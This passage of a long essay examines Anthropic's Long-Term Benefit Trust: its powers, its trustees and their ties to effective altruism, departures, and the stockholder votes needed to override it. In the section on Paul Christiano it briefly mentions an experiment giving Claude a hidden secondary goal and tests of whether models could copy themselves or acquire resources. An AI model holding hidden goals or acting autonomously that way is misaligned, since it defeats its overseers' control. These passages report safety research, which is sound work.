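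The same commenter wondered why Anthropic had chosen a purpose trust over a charitable one. An attorney general would have overseen a charitable trust, but it would probably have been hard for a trust that must consider private investors' returns to qualify as charitable.

Instead, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues do not say how much stock such a group needs or how long it must have held the stock. A minimum holding period would at least keep out an investor who bought stock to attack the trust. In 2023 the longest-standing stockholders were the founders and early investors, many of whom cared about AI safety, but that group would change as people sold their shares.

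Stein-Perlman at first saw the enforcement clause as a possible loophole, "a straightforward way for Anthropic/stockholders to subvert the Trust". He later reported in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that someone independent had told him such a clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious. The reassurance is plausible, because a suit to enforce an agreement has to identify a term the trustees have broken, such as the duty to consult the chief executive before appointing a colleague. That is much narrower than a power to replace trustees whose decisions the company dislikes. The risk comes from broad terms. If the agreement tells trustees to balance profit with the mission, a company that resented their caution could claim they had failed to do so, and even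 a weak claim might worry five trustees on modest pay.

### Notice, information and advice

The Class T stock came with what Anthropic called "protective provisions", which require only that the company tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. Start-up investors usually use the phrase for a list of actions that a company may not take without their consent.

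Two of the actions that require notice to the trust are public. The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained required Anthropic, from July 2024, to give the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying 50% or more of the total voting power. According to loops, who read the September 2026 version, Anthropic must also give notice before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. Either action could put the company's technology in the hands of people the trustees had no part in choosing.

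The purpose of notice, loops suggests, is to give the trust time to act through its directors. Five calendar days is a short time for this. If notice arrives on a Friday afternoon, the trustees have perhaps three working days to understand the deal, meet and speak to their directors. They could hardly recruit a new director in that time, though they could elect someone they had already lined up. The threshold is also high, since Anthropic could sell a single buyer a stake with 40% of the votes without triggering the provision. Stein-Perlman thought he would prefer a threshold of 2%, but he admitted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that he did not know how much of a burden this would be for the company. It might mean a lot of paperwork for a business that sold stock as often as Anthropic did.

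The trustees' right to information is much broader. Under a separate agreement with the company, they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons. Morley and colleagues give as examples the protection of customers' confidential information and requests whose cost or effort would be clearly unreasonable and plainly greater than the benefit. On its face, the trustees' right would cover the results of safety tests on an unreleased model, which concern the trust's purpose directly and are easy to send. The right to request resources may also matter, since the five trustees have other jobs and could need staff or outside experts to make sense of what they receive.

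The trustees' right to request information is still weaker than a requirement that the company inform them, because they have to know that a problem might exist before they can request the documents about it, and the people best placed to alert them work for the company. A trustee who asks for the test results on every new model will learn more than one who waits for the company to report a concern, although the agreement gives both the same powers.

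Finally, as well as selecting directors, the trustees advise the board and leadership on how to maximise the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks, according to Anthropic's announcement of a later appointment. The company has not said that anyone must follow this advice, but it carries weight because the board and leadership know that the trustees can replace a majority of the board.

### An example: the trustees object to a release

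Suppose it is early 2025 and the trust has filled all three of its seats on Anthropic's five-member board. The company plans to release a new model in two weeks. Its testers have found that the model is more useful for making a biological weapon than the previous one. Management believes its filters will block dangerous requests, but the trustees disagree.

The trustees would first have to find out about the disagreement. Neither known example of notice clearly applies, because a company that sells access to a model through its own service keeps the model. The trustees might hear of the plan from a director, an employee or regular contact with the company. They could then use their information rights to ask for the test results, though Anthropic could withhold any material about particular customers.

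Next, they could tell the chief executive and the board that they think the release should wait. Management might agree to a delay to stay on good terms with the trust, but neither the company's account nor the lawyers' describes a term that would oblige it to.

The trustees could also take their concerns to the three directors they had elected. Any of these directors could ask the board to discuss the release, and if all three voted for a delay, they would win by three votes to two. The trustees could not order them to do so, because directors have to make their own judgments. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that directors elected by the trust owe stockholders the same kind of duties as the other directors do. All three might read the test results and conclude in good faith that the filters were adequate.

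If two of them did, the trustees could now remove both and elect replacements without any other stockholder's consent. The hard part would be finding the replacements. The trust had been due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, and Anthropic announced the choice the following May. With two weeks until the launch, the trustees would need candidates who were willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute and had no disqualifying ties to a competitor. If they couldn't find any in time, the model would probably reach customers before the board changed. A new board could still withdraw it, but by then businesses would have begun to build products on it.

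Removing directors before finding replacements could make matters worse. With the two seats empty, the trust would have one director on a board of three. If it removed only one director, the board might split two against two. According to loops, by September 2026 at the latest the certificate gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would probably have no conflict over the release of a model.

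If the trustees found two people in time, the new directors would have to study the evidence before voting, since Delaware law protects a balancing decision only if it is informed. They might also side with management. The trustees could then only replace them too, and by that stage the trustees would have to consider whether the directors were wrong or they themselves had misjudged the risk.

Suppose instead that the three Class T directors vote to delay the release. The chief executive is bound by the board's decision, and if he ignored it, the same three directors could vote to dismiss him. The trust has no other way to bring about his dismissal. NDTV Profit reached the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus, under which the trust exercises its authority through the board's membership and has no direct power over the chief executive. Vox had written of a hope that the structure would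 supply a kind of "kill switch" for dangerous AI, but any such power lay with the directors.

Some matters may have needed more than three votes. Earlier versions of the certificate, loops reports, required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. An unpublished agreement listed these matters. Three of five directors is only 60%, so the trust's majority would have needed a fourth vote or the approval of the investors' own director. The September 2026 certificate no longer contained this rule, and it is not known whether the list covered the dismissal of a chief executive.

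In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. One reason he gave TIME was that directors elected by the trust, unlike OpenAI's, have duties to stockholders. His assurance seems too strong. Those duties limit the reasons a director may act on, but the board can still replace the chief executive, and public benefit law allows directors to put a serious danger to the public ahead of revenue. Israel was also trying to calm people with money at stake, which may have made him more categorical than he would have been in a law journal.

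The aftermath of Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's board better illustrates the practical obstacle. He was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Anthropic's investors and employees would have similar reasons to resist. Directors who voted to remove Dario Amodei over a delayed model would need to be confident that enough of the company's researchers would stay under his successor.

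## 2023 to 2024: the first five trustees and their ties to AI safety and effective altruism

Whether trustees would ever start such a fight with a chief executive depends largely on who they are. Of the first five, Paul Christiano was a leading researcher in AI alignment, and Jason Matheny had spent years on AI policy in and around the US government. Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson ran charities. At least four of the five had worked in or close to effective altruism or AI safety. Only Christiano and Matheny had a professional background in AI, and both had left the trust by the end of April 2024.

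Vox called the list of trustees impressive but said it drew "disproportionately from one particular social movement". In *Anthropic Observations*, Mowshowitz quoted the passage and agreed that the picks were "very EA-flavored". He could vouch only for Christiano as an individual pick because he didn't know the other four.

| Trustee | Post in 2023 | Closest tie to effective altruism or AI safety | Professional background in AI |
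|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | Former research director, Future of Humanity Institute | Policy and research management |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Works in global development, a field the movement supports | None evident from her post |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director, GiveWell | None evident from his posts |
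| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Prominent alignment researcher and writer on effective altruist forums | Technical research |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Ran an organisation that supports the movement | None evident from his post |

### How Anthropic chose them

According to Anthropic, its board and some observers chose the trustees, while TIME reported that the company's executives had picked them. Both accounts can be true, because the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were both executives and directors. In July 2023 the other two directors were Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and Yasmin Razavi. Razavi had led an investment round that closed only that May, when most of the year-long search for trustees was presumably over. Unless other directors served before her, the Amodeis and Muehlhauser probably did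 most of the choosing.

According to TIME, the founders wanted expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Christiano brought expertise in AI safety and Matheny in national security. Bahl and Shah fit well under social enterprise, and Robinson less well, since his organisation existed to support a movement. There was a reasonable case for having charity managers on the trust, because its main job is to recruit directors, and someone who has run a large non-profit has hired senior people, answered to a board and kept an organisation to a purpose other than profit.

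But Anthropic also said it had looked for people with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". Nothing in the careers of Bahl, Shah or Robinson, as the company and the press described them, showed this. They may have gained this understanding from reading and conversation, since AI risk was a common subject among effective altruists by then, but outsiders could not verify that they had it.

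The company probably also wanted people it could get along with. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser, spoke with Anthropic while it was working on the trust. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, she said that stability was "a key" and that the founders didn't want their company to fall apart. Morley and colleagues described the trust's rules as a compromise between "a degree of independence" for the trustees and "a close working relationship" with the company.

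### Jason Matheny

Matheny's 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that even very unlikely catastrophes could be worth a lot of money to prevent, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. He used protection against asteroids as his example. The argument is an early version of longtermism, the view, common among effective altruists, that the lives of people in the distant future matter as much as lives today. It is also close to the purpose in Anthropic's charter, the "long-term benefit of humanity".

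Before 2009 he was director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied large questions about humanity's prospects. The institute later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. He managed a programme on combining many people's forecasts of world events and later became the agency's director. He also co-chaired the task force that wrote the federal government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research. In 2017, while he was a senior intelligence official, the Centre for Effective Altruism published his talk "Effective altruism in government".

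Matheny then served on a national commission on AI and security, and became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that concentrates on AI. He next led White House policy on technology and national security, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), and took over RAND in July 2022. In these jobs he funded, directed and advised on research, so he knew how governments deal with dangerous technology. But his doctorate is in applied economics, and he would have needed a specialist's help to judge the results of a model's safety tests.

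RAND also shared a funder with Anthropic. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI* (2023), which reproduces a summary of Politico's reporting, RAND received more than $15 million that year from a group financed by a Facebook co-founder. The group was Open Philanthropy and the co-founder was Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic's first round. Liberty Nation, a conservative site that relayed Politico's findings, reported that two AI fellows at RAND were funded by another organisation that Open Philanthropy financed.

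Muehlhauser sat on the board that chose Matheny as a trustee. He also led grantmaking on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND the money in the same year. No source shows that he proposed Matheny or approved RAND's grants, and almost anyone filling the national security place would have considered Matheny because of his career. Still, a company seeking trustees with some distance from its backers would have noticed the connection.

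### Paul Christiano

Christiano had worked closely with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He was at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led the team working on the alignment of language models, and he wrote at least three papers with Amodei in 2017 and 2018. The best known is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders, also co-wrote.

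The paper describes a way to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and the system then trains to score well on those predictions. AI companies later used this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into helpful assistants. One weakness is that a system can learn behaviour that looks good to a human judge but isn't. In later papers, Christiano and Amodei worked on the related problem of how people can supervise a system whose work is too difficult for them to check. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which has won.

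The trust would need Christiano's kind of technical knowledge in a dispute over a model. *Anthropic Observations* recounts an experiment from the Vox profile in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to give a version of Claude a hidden secondary goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether training with human feedback would remove it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, thought it might. If trustees had to weigh a disagreement like that, Christiano could follow the technical arguments himself, while the others would have to decide whose judgment to trust.

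He founded the Alignment Research Center in April 2021. Besides its theoretical work, the centre set up a team to test whether AI models had dangerous abilities. In March 2023 the centre reported that it had tested early versions of Claude and of OpenAI's GPT-4 to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire money or computing power without human help. It concluded that the models did not seem able to.

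Christiano had no powers as a trustee when these tests took place, because the trust acquired its powers in May 2023. But Anthropic's search for trustees was probably well under way by March, so the company may already have been considering him while his organisation was testing its model. Anthropic announced him as a trustee in September 2023, and the testing team did not announce its separation from his centre until December, when it became an independent non-profit called METR. Between those announcements, he led the parent organisation of an outside evaluator while helping to oversee one of the companies whose models it had evaluated.

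The main risk was that an observer might count Christiano's seat on the trust and his centre's tests of Claude as two independent checks on Anthropic, though he was involved in both. It's hard to see who would have gained from this overlap. A tester could have gone easy on Claude to please Anthropic, but Christiano had unusually strong reasons not to want that. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%.

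His ties to effective altruism were looser than his ties to AI safety. TheWrap counted him among the trustees connected to the movement because he wrote prolifically on its forums. He never worked for Anthropic, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls Anthropic's main rival, appointed him to its board and its safety committee. He seems to have been more committed to AI safety than to any one company. The appointment also suggests that few people have the technical knowledge and standing for this sort of job, since the foundation chose someone Anthropic had chosen three years earlier.

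### Bahl, Shah and Robinson

Shah chaired the trust. He ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation, and had been managing director of GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded GiveWell. Shah had therefore worked in the same small group of institutions as the president's family, though this doesn't show that he was close to the couple.

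Robinson had the most direct tie to effective altruism. He ran Effective Ventures US on an interim basis, which Vox described as a foundation for the movement's causes. According to Anthropic (2026), by the time he left the trust in January 2026 he was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's leading organisation.

Bahl had the weakest tie to effective altruism. Evidence Action works on global development, a field to which effective altruists give heavily, but neither Vox nor TheWrap described a personal connection between her and the movement. TheWrap counted "at least two" trustees with ties to it, Christiano and Robinson. Counting Shah's years at GiveWell and Matheny's time at the Future of Humanity Institute brings the number to four. Bahl would be a fifth only if working in a field that effective altruists favor counts as a tie.

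Effective altruism's structure largely explains why ties to the movement were more common among the trustees than knowledge of AI. Effective altruists who work on global health and those who work on AI safety meet at the same conferences and often apply to the same funders. A board that looks for able managers through those networks will find people who run health charities and have probably heard the case for worrying about AI, but who may not be able to assess an AI model.

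### Two departures

Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to a note from Anthropic reproduced in the comments on Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. By then, that work affected Anthropic's business. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI introduced reporting requirements for AI developers, and Politico found that RAND researchers had been a driving force behind them. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) added that some RAND employees had voiced concerns about the organisation's AI work at a meeting, and that a reporter had obtained a recording of it. These stories appeared the month Matheny left, but nothing shows that they prompted his decision.

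Whatever prompted Matheny to leave, the conflict was real. He was helping to choose Anthropic's directors while running RAND, which could recommend rules that helped or hurt Anthropic against its competitors. A rival could complain that RAND's advice favoured Anthropic, and if the advice was hard on the company, its investors could ask whether Matheny had a second agenda. He owned no Anthropic stock, so the conflict was between his two jobs. Anthropic accepted this as a reason to leave, although it otherwise describes the trustees' independence mostly in terms of money.

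Christiano left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body within the Department of Commerce. He told TIME that he had resigned before starting there. TIME described him as leading the institute, but Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives his title as Head of AI Safety, one of five leadership posts the department announced on 16 April. Holding both roles would have been hard to justify, because a government official working on the safety of advanced models would also have been helping to choose the directors of a company that makes them.

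In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity, and critics had raised the same objection about the trust. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended his qualifications for some of the work. The department appointed him despite the reported opposition.

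Both men left because of jobs that their knowledge of AI had qualified them for. Any part-time body that wants AI experts but cannot offer them equity or a full-time career has this problem. Governments, research institutes and rival companies want the same people, and a job with any of them can create a conflict of interest. The head of a health charity is much less likely to face one, so a trust that takes conflicts seriously can unintentionally lose more of its specialists than its generalists.

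Anthropic said that the remaining trustees would elect replacements in due course. The first was Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, in June 2025.

| Period | Trustees in office | Length |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Four: Bahl, Shah, Christiano, Robinson | About four months |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | Three: Bahl, Shah, Robinson | About 14 months |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | Four: Bahl, Shah, Robinson, Fontaine | About seven months |

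It took about 18 months to replace one of the two trustees who had left, and that still brought the trust to only four members. The original search had found five trustees in a year. During the delay, in November 2024, the trust gained the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board, when its only members were three charity executives.

Outsiders were slow to learn of this. A TIME article about the trust at the end of May 2024 reported Christiano's resignation but not Matheny's, which had happened five months earlier. Stein-Perlman, one of the trust's closest outside observers, at first inferred from the article that Matheny was still a trustee. He later corrected himself and wrote that it was "maybe quite concerning" if the trust had lost its two AI safety experts and did not replace them with others. A later contributor to the discussion *The Time article is materially wrong about a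 bunch of stuff* was also worried about the long period with three trustees and the lack of outside AI safety expertise on the trust or the board.

The delay is partly excusable. A suitable candidate had to understand AI, hold no stake in Anthropic and have no other job that created a conflict of interest, which ruled out many potential candidates. Three trustees could evidently still act, since the trust announced its first choice of director, the technology executive Jay Kreps, that May. They could also ask the company for information or resources to make up for what they lacked, but the people who would have known best what to ask for had left.

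### Social and financial independence

In 2026 Anthropic described the trustees as "independent of the company's management and investors", explaining that they hold no equity, do not share in the profits and receive pay only for their time and service. Someone who has known the chief executive for years could meet all these conditions. They mainly support the claim of independence from investors, which is largely a matter of money. Independence from management also depends on friendship, gratitude and reputation, and on whether a trustee starts from the same assumptions as the people he or she oversees.

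A trustee who owns no Anthropic shares may still run an organisation whose donors own some. In 2023 RAND, which Matheny ran, took millions from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Moskovitz, held a stake in Anthropic. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. This removed his personal interest, but money for good causes now depended on Anthropic's value. The effect on any one trustee would be remote, and it would be unfair to suggest that Matheny voted with RAND's grants in mind. But most charity executives spend much of their time raising money and know who their donors are.

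Christiano had written papers with at least three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Christopher Olah. Matheny, Shah and Robinson had less direct documented connections, through a shared funder, a former employer or a common movement, and Bahl had almost none even of this kind. These ties make it likely that most of the trustees had colleagues and acquaintances in common with the founders, and that a public quarrel with Anthropic would have been awkward for them in the circles where they worked. They do not prove that any particular trustee was a friend of the Amodeis or deferred to them.

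Anthropic's best reply is that these people were chosen because they shared its concern about catastrophic risk. Investors already had directors and lawyers to look after their returns, and the trust was meant to be a counterweight. A trustee who was indifferent to catastrophic risk would do that job badly. In 2022 and 2023, most of the people who had thought hard about such risks had some link to AI safety or effective altruism. Excluding them all would have left candidates who were more distant from the founders but knew less about what to look for.

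This reply is strong when the threat comes from outside investors, but much weaker when it comes from the founders. If a large stockholder pressed Anthropic to skip a round of safety tests, trustees who shared the founders' fears would probably side with the founders, and their shared beliefs would strengthen the trust. If Dario Amodei argued for a risky release on the grounds that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead, a trustee who had accepted that reasoning for years would find it harder to reject than a stranger would. Trustees also had to accept the company's basic premise to some degree. Someone who thought that safety-minded people shouldn't build frontier models at all would probably have refused the job, if Anthropic had offered it.

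Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 is evidence that people from these circles can act against a chief executive. TheWrap noted that some of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. One of them, Helen Toner, now runs the Georgetown think tank that Matheny founded. But Altman was less close to the movement than Anthropic's leaders, and directors may find it easier to remove someone whose motives they already doubt than someone they admire but consider mistaken.

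The reply is also a better justification for some trustees than for others. It explains the choice of Christiano almost completely and that of Matheny fairly well, since both combined concern about catastrophe with relevant knowledge. Shah's and Robinson's ties to the movement were evidence of good intentions, but not of an ability to recognise a dangerous decision. From April 2024, therefore, the trust had the drawback of a narrow circle without much of the expertise that had made that circle attractive.

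When Robinson left in 2026, he said he was grateful that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Bahl's farewell was similarly warm, but people are usually polite when they leave. The trust exists because a company's incentives can defeat its leaders' good intentions, so a trustee's confidence in their character offers little reassurance.

The trust could have been more separate from Anthropic. One critic proposed that it have a full-time member with expertise in AI, who would spend much of the week talking to employees and outside specialists. The critic also suggested that the trustees could wait until they had chosen a new director before telling Anthropic's leadership and existing board who it was. This second idea seemed to the critic to have serious drawbacks. The critic was not sure about recommending it, but thought it could be a good choice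 if the trust had independent staff and full-time members.

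## Late 2023 to 2025: whether stockholders could overrule the trust

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's documents clearly gave them the legal power to do so, but they lacked the practical power to make their decision last. Microsoft, the venture capitalists and the employees had no vote, yet they forced his return within five days because OpenAI could hardly function without them.

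A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so its legal power depended on terms that outsiders had not seen. If the trustees did act against the chief executive, investors and staff could also resist them, as OpenAI's investors and staff had resisted its board.

Readers of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, argued about whether OpenAI's board had been powerless. One pointed out that in the days after the board dismissed Altman, the odds of his quick return on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were often below 50%, and thought the dismissal could have worked in slightly different circumstances. Another replied that the odds reflected only what the bettors did not know, such as the strength of Microsoft's position. The reply is right about the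 markets, but a power that fails once may still work another time, and a chief executive who knows this has some reason to be careful.

### Two audiences

After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic had to reassure customers and investors that its own structure would not fail in the same way. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even after it had filled three of the five board seats. This was literally true, but the three directors it elected could vote to remove them. Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who had talked to Anthropic about the design, was asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic and answered, "Yes, I think we could". Paul Rubillo, who had invested in the Series C round, told TheWrap that the trust gave him some sense of security, but that the situation was new to everyone.

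Dario Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder" for such a crisis to happen. But Noah Feldman, the Harvard professor who had advised on the early design, said that even the best designs sometimes fail.

The company told investors that the trust would not upend the business, while telling the public that the trust could hold the business to its mission. Both can be true if the trust rarely acts. But one critic argued in 2025 that reassuring investors had weakened the trust, because an institution's power depends partly on whether people expect it to use that power. This seems right, since investors who have heard that a dismissal cannot happen will probably see one as a breach of faith and fight it harder than if the company had warned them.

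Some people doubted that any such structure would be adequate. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote in The Economist that companies' self-regulation would be unenforceable under pressure for profit, and that governments had to act. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, told TIME that Anthropic had done better than OpenAI but that no form of corporate governance was adequate for the most advanced AI. He expected the real test to come when Anthropic ran short of money and a large technology company offered it capital on unwelcome terms.

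### What the company disclosed in 2023

Anthropic called the stockholder override a "failsafe" in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained more seats, because Anthropic would by then have more experience with the structure and the stakes would be higher.

A month later, Morley and colleagues, lawyers who had helped draft the trust, added that a "single, harmonized set of processes" governed significant amendments to the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company. This suggests that a vote large enough to change one document would also be enough to change the others.

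Neither account gave a percentage, so it was impossible to judge how easily stockholders could use the failsafe. A supermajority could mean 60%, which a few large investors might reach quickly, or 95%, which would give almost any substantial stockholder a veto.

### Stein-Perlman's argument

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman focused on this gap, arguing mainly that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. If the threshold was low, a few investors could cancel the trust's powers, and he thought Amazon and Google might already hold a large fraction of the shares. Investors might never need to hold a vote, because trustees who knew they would lose their powers if they angered investors could avoid doing so. Outsiders would then see no conflict between the trust and the company.

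He also said that Anthropic knew what information people needed to assess the trust and had chosen not to publish it. He could hardly imagine how releasing a few percentages would hurt the company unless they were embarrassing. He accepted that somebody might need to step in if the trust collapsed or abused its position, and he did not argue that it should have as much power as possible. He wanted Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the trust and promise to announce any changes. He thought it might be enough for an auditor to read the trust agreement and report on it.

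The word "powerless" drew the most objections. One reader would use it only if investors could easily stop the trust from doing its main job, for example with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. This was a reasonable view of the formal rules, since Anthropic had promised that overruling the trust would take a supermajority. Another reader thought the chance that the trust was powerless should be taken seriously and was perhaps more than 10%. The two estimates are closer than they look because the second reader did not share the first's narrow definition.

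A different reader suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms rather than weak ones. After OpenAI's crisis, a document that gave five outsiders firm control of the board could have alarmed investors and staff. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the trust's independence and about investors' dislike of it. The reader had already mentioned another problem with the suggestion, that the largest investors presumably knew the terms anyway.

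### The vote required

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. As he read the certificate, stockholders could approve a change to the trust's position in two ways. The founders, the Series A investors and the other holders of voting preferred stock could each approve it in separate votes, or all voting stockholders could vote together and meet a single, higher threshold.

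| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Class by class (all three)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than half | At least half |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| **Or all voting stock together** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Neither the trust's own Class T stock nor non-voting preferred stock counts towards the total. The class-by-class route also excludes common stock held by anyone other than the founders, such as employees.

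Stein-Perlman thought that if Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" referred to these terms, it was "odd and misleading". He probably had the class-by-class route in mind, because it needed only simple majorities until November 2025. The timing also does not quite fit the announcement, because the thresholds rise only once, a year after the trust gained the right to fill its third seat. From November 2024 to November 2025, the trust could choose most of the board while stockholders could still use the lower thresholds.

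He reads the certificate as also requiring the votes of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five, to change the Class T terms.

| Seats the trust has filled | Directors elected by others | Trust-elected directors whose votes they would need |
|---|---|---|
| One | Four | None |
| Two | Three | One |
| Three | Two | Two |

This protects the trust well once it has filled its seats, especially since the trustees can remove a director who seems likely to vote for the change. The protection is weaker if a seat stays empty. Stein-Perlman said it would give the trust "tons of protection" against amendments to the certificate, though not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement.

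### Whose votes counted

In May 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that Amazon and Google, two large investors, held no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and their stock would not count in an override. A person familiar with the matter said that each owned less than 15% of the company. Israel added that Series B stock carried no votes either. The buyers of the Series B shares held by the bankrupt exchange FTX therefore got no say over the trust.

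Stein-Perlman then tried to work out who held the rest but gave up. In a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and that he could not tell which investors had which. What he learned still reassured him, and he tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable".

Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven founders on 30 September 2026, including certain stock options. If their voting stock was split as evenly in earlier years, any four of them held a majority of it. Five would hold about 71%, so meeting the 75% threshold requires six. Dario and Daniela Amodei together hold almost 29% of the founders' shares, which would let them block the class-by-class route on their own.

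### A worked example

The size of the other holdings is not public, so the figures in this example are invented, apart from the limit on Amazon's and Google's stakes and the even split among the founders. In the example, Anthropic has 1,000 shares besides the Class T stock.

| Holder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, 20 shares each | 140 | 140 |
| Series A investors | 100 | 100 |
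| Other voting preferred stock | 240 | 240 |
| Employees and other holders of voting common stock | 120 | 120 |
| Amazon | 140 | 0 |
| Google | 140 | 0 |
| Series B and other non-voting stock | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

If everyone votes together, an override needs 450 of the 600 votes until November 2025. The investors and employees have 460 between them, so they can override the trust without any founders if almost all of them agree. From November 2025, an override needs 510 votes, so they must also win over at least three founders.

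The class-by-class route is easier. Before November 2025, it took four founders with 80 votes between them, 51 votes from the Series A investors and 121 from the other preferred holders. That is 252 votes, or 42% of the total, so it could succeed even if every other vote was opposed. After November 2025, it takes six founders with 120 votes between them, 50 votes from the Series A investors and 180 from the other preferred holders, which is 350 votes, or about 58%.

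Amazon and Google could not force an override in this example even if their shares carried votes. They would have 280 of the 880 votes and a slim majority of the "other voting preferred" class, but they would still need founders and Series A investors to join them. Their lack of votes therefore matters less than those who argued over it suggested. It mainly leaves the decision to a smaller group, many of whom are founders or early backers.

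One reader of Stein-Perlman's first post had instead wanted to spread the decision more widely by giving each stockholder votes in proportion to the square root of their holding. Someone with 10,000 shares would have only ten times as many votes as someone with 100, so current and former employees would have more influence. The reader acknowledged that a large investor could get around this by dividing its stake among many shell companies.

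The example's figures could be well off, but the class-by-class route requires the founders' approval regardless. If investors want a reckless release and the founders side with the trustees, the investors can't use that route. If the trustees fall out with the founders, for instance by backing directors who want to dismiss Dario Amodei, the founders might well join the investors to get rid of the trust. The override is therefore a greater danger to the trustees when they restrain the founders than when they help the founders restrain investors.

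The balance of votes could also change. Stein-Perlman noted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that Anthropic's ability to create or transfer voting power might be important. According to loops, a simple majority of the board can issue stock that the certificate already authorises. New voting preferred stock would dilute the existing holders in that class. Directors elected by the trust could refuse to issue it once they held most of the board's votes, but they would have to notice how it might affect the override, and Anthropic often had urgent reasons to raise money.

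### Replies from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic published no detailed reply to Stein-Perlman. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at the company, told him he expected it to publish more about its governance. Someone else who had often put questions to the company said its employees could not give anything that looked like an official answer about its commitments. If so, the lack of a detailed reply is weak evidence about whether the company had a good answer.

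An Anthropic employee defended the trust in an online discussion in 2025, arguing that its right to choose most of the board could not be changed without its approval, except through some extremely difficult amendments. The employee complained that outside readers of the certificate had misunderstood basic points such as who held which shares. The employee also said that abolishing the trust without a good replacement was one of the things that would make them resign.

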